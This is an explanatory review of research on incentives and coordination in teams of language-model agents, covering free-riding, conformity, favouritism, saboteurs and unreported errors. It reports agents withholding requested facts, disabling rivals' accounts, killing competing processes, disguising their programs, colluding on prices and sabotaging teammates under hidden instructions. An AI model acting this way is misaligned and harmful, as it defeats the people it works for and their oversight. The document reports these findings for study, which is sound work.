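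If an agent doesn't know anyone needs help, telling it to check its teammates' queues would be a more direct remedy than giving it a bonus for helping. But inattention is a less convincing explanation for o3, whose teammates asked it for specific facts. Wu and colleagues' information-sharing tests don't show whether current models would still bargain over free information, because the model has to get a fact from a teammate, not decide whether to give one away. Their negotiation tasks give each side its own points, but the two sides divide items that only one of them can have, and the score depends on the best deal for the team.

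Other studies have found conflicting evidence on whether stronger models make better teammates. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate, and the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), however, GPT-5.4 ranked second in basic skill but coordinated worse than a much smaller Gemma 4 model at the hardest level. Capability probably helps agents track who needs what but doesn't ensure that they act on it.

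### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

o3's poor result resembles an earlier finding about public goods games, in which contributing does have a cost. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally, even among players who put in nothing. Player i receives

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

where e is the player's starting tokens, c_i is its contribution and α is the multiplier. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used seven copies of a model, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pot, a player gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Everyone does best individually by free-riding, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything. In each of 15 rounds, players could also choose between a group that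 allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more reasoning means more selfishness. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs. The prompt stated no goal, so these agents weren't disobeying an instruction when they free-rode, whereas o3 did disobey one when it withheld facts.

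Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a single-round game with four players. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Making GPT-4o reason in 15 steps cut its rate to 33%. This is better evidence that reasoning matters, because it compares the model with itself. However, in the example they give, one of the steps was an instruction to ensure the model's self-interest. The effect was small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it.

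Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The company that developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's reasoning ability, size or generation did, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters more than these factors. Over successive versions, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Anyone who upgrades the model used by a team of agents should therefore test its cooperation again.

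A test of whether agents help each other when helping is free should vary the wording as well as the payoffs. Bin Tareaf (2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*) tested twelve open-weight models and found that reversing the order of the two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

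## Which incentive problems are new in teams of language models?

The small networks in the games Cleanup and Harvest had no earlier training, so how they treated one another came from the game and its rewards. Language model agents are often copies of a single model and bring social behavior learned in earlier training into the team, and both differences change what a reward scheme can do.

### One model in every role

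Many teams run every role on the same weights, as Zarov and colleagues' nine-agent organisation does. Sharing weights doesn't turn individual rewards into a team reward, so an agent can still be rewarded for exploiting a teammate that runs on the same model.

Let A and B be two roles played by a model with weights θ, and let r_A and r_B be their individual rewards. Training multiplies each role's gradient by that role's reward, averaged over many runs:

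$$g_{\text{own}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_A \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_A \mid s_A) + r_B \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_B \mid s_B) \,\big]$$

A team reward of r_A + r_B multiplies both gradients by the sum, which adds two terms:

$$g_{\text{team}} = g_{\text{own}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_B \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_A \mid s_A) + r_A \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_B \mid s_B) \,\big]$$

The added terms account for how A's action affects B's reward and how B's action affects A's reward. Individual rewards leave these terms out, whether or not the roles share weights.

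Suppose one model plays both agents in the shared chore and helps with probability p. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, whatever the other agent does. With individual rewards, each role contributes −1 to the gradient on p, for a total of −2, so the model learns to shirk. A team reward also counts the +3 that each role's help gives the other, so the total becomes −2 + 6 = +4 and the model learns to help. Piche and colleagues' models became greedy while playing copies of themselves, as this calculation predicts.

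Shared weights make agents act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes copies of one model that all settled on the same strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then defected at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Agents competing for a system with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

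This similarity makes it harder for an incentive to divide work among agents. In Cleanup, two agents in each guilty group ended up doing most of the cleaning while the others collected apples. Copies with the same prompt may all respond to a cleaning bonus in the same way, so that everyone cleans or nobody does. Different role descriptions, or a shared list on which agents claim tasks, could lead the copies to do different work.

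### Whose reward is it?

When copies of a model serve one owner, the owner wants the best total result, regardless of which copy produces it. Giving each copy its own reward is therefore only a training method. It helps if that reward measures the copy's contribution with less noise, as a difference reward does. Rewarding each copy for the tasks it finishes doesn't guarantee this, and if it creates a social dilemma, the developer could have avoided it.

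Agents that work for different owners really do have separate interests, and the same model may work for both sides of a dispute. Anthropic had three copies of a model convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes and disguised their own programs. Over 120 episodes per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Conflicting instructions were enough to cause these conflicts, without any training on rival rewards.

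*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday tasks such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Two remedies helped without changing anyone's payoff. Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly helped with the shared budget, and blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders.

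Agents with different owners can also cooperate when they should compete. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one used the public listings to match prices to the penny. Training such sellers on the sum of their profits would teach them to act as a cartel.

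### Yielding to a reported consensus

People often put less effort into a task as their group grows, which psychologists call social loafing. Shehata and Li (2026) looked for something similar in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, using 22,500 runs across three models. In each run, a model had to find an ID by linking three facts scattered among system logs. Every prompt also contained a wrong ID, presented as an unverified guess. Some prompts added that one or more auditors, identified as well-known models, would check the answer. If there were two or more auditors, the prompt said they had already agreed on the wrong ID.

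The background text came from three benchmarks, though the task itself was always the same.

| Correct answers (%) | No auditors | One, no stated view | Two, agreed on wrong ID | Five, agreed on wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software issues | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, assistant tasks | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant tasks | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
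| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software issues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversations | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

Shehata and Li call the fall in accuracy "cognitive loafing", but most of it looks more like yielding to a majority. A single auditor with no stated view changed accuracy by at most 4 points in eight of nine combinations of model and background. The large drop came when the prompt claimed a consensus. No condition had a single auditor endorse the wrong ID, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of auditors from the effect of the claim that they agreed. Moving from two auditors to five usually raised accuracy, which we wouldn't expect from loafing, although the mix of auditors changed too.

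GPT-5.4's written reasoning supports this interpretation. With two auditors and the software background, it scored 3.4 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts but gave the right answer only 23% of the time. In many runs it apparently did much of the work and then reported the group's answer. The exception is the conversation background, where one auditor with no stated view cut accuracy from 98% to 25%, but GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of runs. That is closer to giving up on the task.

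The auditors existed only as a line in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence of how hard agents work in a live team. The response did vary greatly between models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong ID.

### Herding in large populations

A consensus can also form through the agents' own choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, judge 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this independently, while 16 groups of 720 agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received from their own group. Eight of those groups also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

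Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent ones. When the titles were in random order, the average shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with people; when popular songs came first, it was four times as large. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the groups with ranked lists predicted later popularity better than the independent agents' choices did, suggesting that early accidents had lasting effects.

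In the human experiment, later choices moved back towards independent taste in 15 of 16 groups, but the language models' choices did not consistently do so. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real songs and sampled as many as they liked. More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first.

### Why conformity may need another remedy

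In the song experiment, following the other agents saved no work, because every agent had to read four sets of lyrics. This made it different from free-riding, although an agent that does either adds little to what the team already has. The agents weren't rewarded for agreement or accuracy. Earlier training may have rewarded the models for agreeing with users, but a team's developer can't go back and remove that reward.

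A new reward may not help either. Suppose five agents vote on an answer, and each is right 70% of the time when it works alone. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if they answer in turn and the last four copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

If one of the four copiers starts working alone, the others still outvote it. The team's result doesn't change, so a team reward gives that agent no incentive to keep working alone. Rewarding each agent for a correct answer doesn't help either, because copying and working alone both succeed 70% of the time, and copying uses fewer tokens.

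The direct fix is to hide the answers until every agent has written its own. The gain would be smaller than 14 points if the agents were copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. When agents must see each other's views, the order can affect accuracy. In one of Shehata and Li's comparisons, listing the same two auditors in the opposite order raised accuracy from 37% to 61%.

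A developer can distinguish free-riding from conformity by changing the reward and the visible answers separately. If an agent works harder for a larger share of the reward, it was probably free-riding. An agent that does better when the software replays the run with its teammates' answers hidden was probably conforming.

### Favouring one's own group

In a team with separate groups, such as coders and testers, agents may also favor their own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made separate test decisions, with or without the group names and the record of those rounds. In one version the agent had to give all the points away, and in the other it could keep some.

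Favouritism is measured as the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other group. The table shows how much the group names alone added to this difference, and how much more the record added.

| Added favouritism (points) | Names, giving is free | Names, giving has a cost | Record, giving is free | Record, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
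| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, group names alone were often enough for agents to give most of the points to their own group, so the record could add little. Once agents could keep points, the names had less effect and the record became the main cause of favouritism. Most models also favoured strangers with their group's name.

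Chen then replaced the real record with scripted ones. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the script showed the groups sharing equally, and it reversed when the script showed the agent's own group favouring the other side. This happened in all 15 OpenAI models tested. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, responded strongly to a scripted record of groups favouring themselves.

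So this favouritism is mostly conformity to what the agent has seen its group do. Changing what the agents see may work better than rewarding them for sharing. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, 11 of the 15 models followed the individual's, so a team log could list who helped whom without group labels. However, the size of the effect depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the record's effect on GPT-4.1 mini.

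### When a teammate is faulty

Conformity is especially harmful when the agent that others follow is wrong or working against the team. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested how teams respond to a bad member in a four-player version of the cooking game Overcooked. All four agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini. In most of the 720 games, a hidden instruction made one agent misbehave about 30% of the time while its messages still sounded cooperative. This saboteur broke its promises, took over other agents' jobs or left food in inconvenient places. The study also included games with no saboteur.

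| Games in which a single message did this (%) | Broken promises | Taking others' jobs | Misplaced food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the saboteur | 90 | 88 | 97 |
| Also described the problem | 61 | 54 | 31 |
| Also said what to do | 12 | 20 | 13 |

Misplaced food did the most damage. It also took teams the longest to notice, because they had to follow the whole kitchen's progress rather than compare one agent's words with its next move. Teams clearly recovered from broken promises, but not from misplaced food. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the agent and describing the problem in the same message. The evidence is only a correlation, and a problem that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around.

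The saboteur's behaviour was fixed, so persuasion could not work. In nearly half of the messages correcting a broken promise, the speaker took over the job itself.

A stronger instruction to identify whoever was causing trouble helped with the hardest type of sabotage, but it cut output by 37.5% in teams with no saboteur. Suppose a healthy team serves eight soups without the instruction and five with it, while a sabotaged team serves four without it and five with it. The instruction then raises average output only if more than three-quarters of teams contain a saboteur. A bonus for every accusation could also reduce output in healthy teams.

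Anthropic tested agents for too much trust and too little. In one task, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the other task, a group of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were known only to individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. More suspicion might help with the lying scout, but it would make groups less likely to believe a teammate who is the only one with the decisive fact.

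### Errors that the score doesn't show

Sabotage in the kitchen reduced the number of soups, so rewarding agents for soups would give them a reason to deal with it. A coding team's reward, however, may depend on tests that miss some errors. An agent that notices one of these errors in a teammate's work gains no reward by reporting it, and the team may lose reward if the repair takes too long or breaks code that had passed the tests.

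Suppose four runs contain the same hidden error. If all four pass the tests, every GRPO advantage is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages reporting. But if one agent reports the error and its team runs out of turns during the repair, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The run with the report gets an advantage of −1.73, and each silent run gets +0.58.

Credit assignment does not change this, because it divides the same score. If the software re-ran the failed team without the report, the team would pass, so the report would get a difference reward of −1.

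The argument is weaker when hidden errors are sometimes caught. A team reward favours reporting if, for example, a final test catches the error 10% of the time and repairs fail only when the team runs out of turns, which happens 3% of the time. Models may also report errors out of habit, much as Fable 5 protected its scripted partner at a loss to itself. Training doesn't change that habit as long as every run passes, but a few failed repairs could weaken it.

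Heo and colleagues and Anthropic both used models with fixed weights, so their experiments can't settle the matter. To test it directly, researchers could plant errors that the training tests miss, then train one team on those tests alone and another on a score that also includes hidden checks. They would count how often each team reported the planted errors and raised false alarms, before and after training.

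Developers could also plant errors and reward agents for reporting them. If an agent earns 1 for a true report and loses 0.25 for a false one, it gains on average by reporting whenever it is more than 20% sure. This would still reward agents only for reporting the kinds of error the developer thought to plant.

### Teams of up to a thousand agents

In large working teams, coordination has been a more visible problem than laziness. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but these often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more of their work, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. A bonus for merged changes would therefore have rewarded agents for avoiding one another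 as well as for working together.

Agents showed little sign of loafing in a search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic compared a team of 45 Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum with agents working alone. In the parts of the code that both had searched, the team used about as many tokens per vulnerability as the agents working alone.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger team at Anthropic. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 results from an earlier proof. That earlier proof took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and used about three times as many output tokens.

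The first attempts at the earlier proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving them to a platform with a better shared record solved this. The platform linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on and showed which statements were ready to work on. It also kept a plain-language description of each statement, which Anthropic says let agents find and reuse existing results. The team of 1,000 instead used a general database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

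Sharing computing resources also caused problems. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed the need for an incentive to use shared resources sparingly.

The finished proof doesn't show how evenly the 999 helpers contributed. But proofs have the unusual advantage that the proof-checking software rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a helper can't pass on a faulty argument that looks right.
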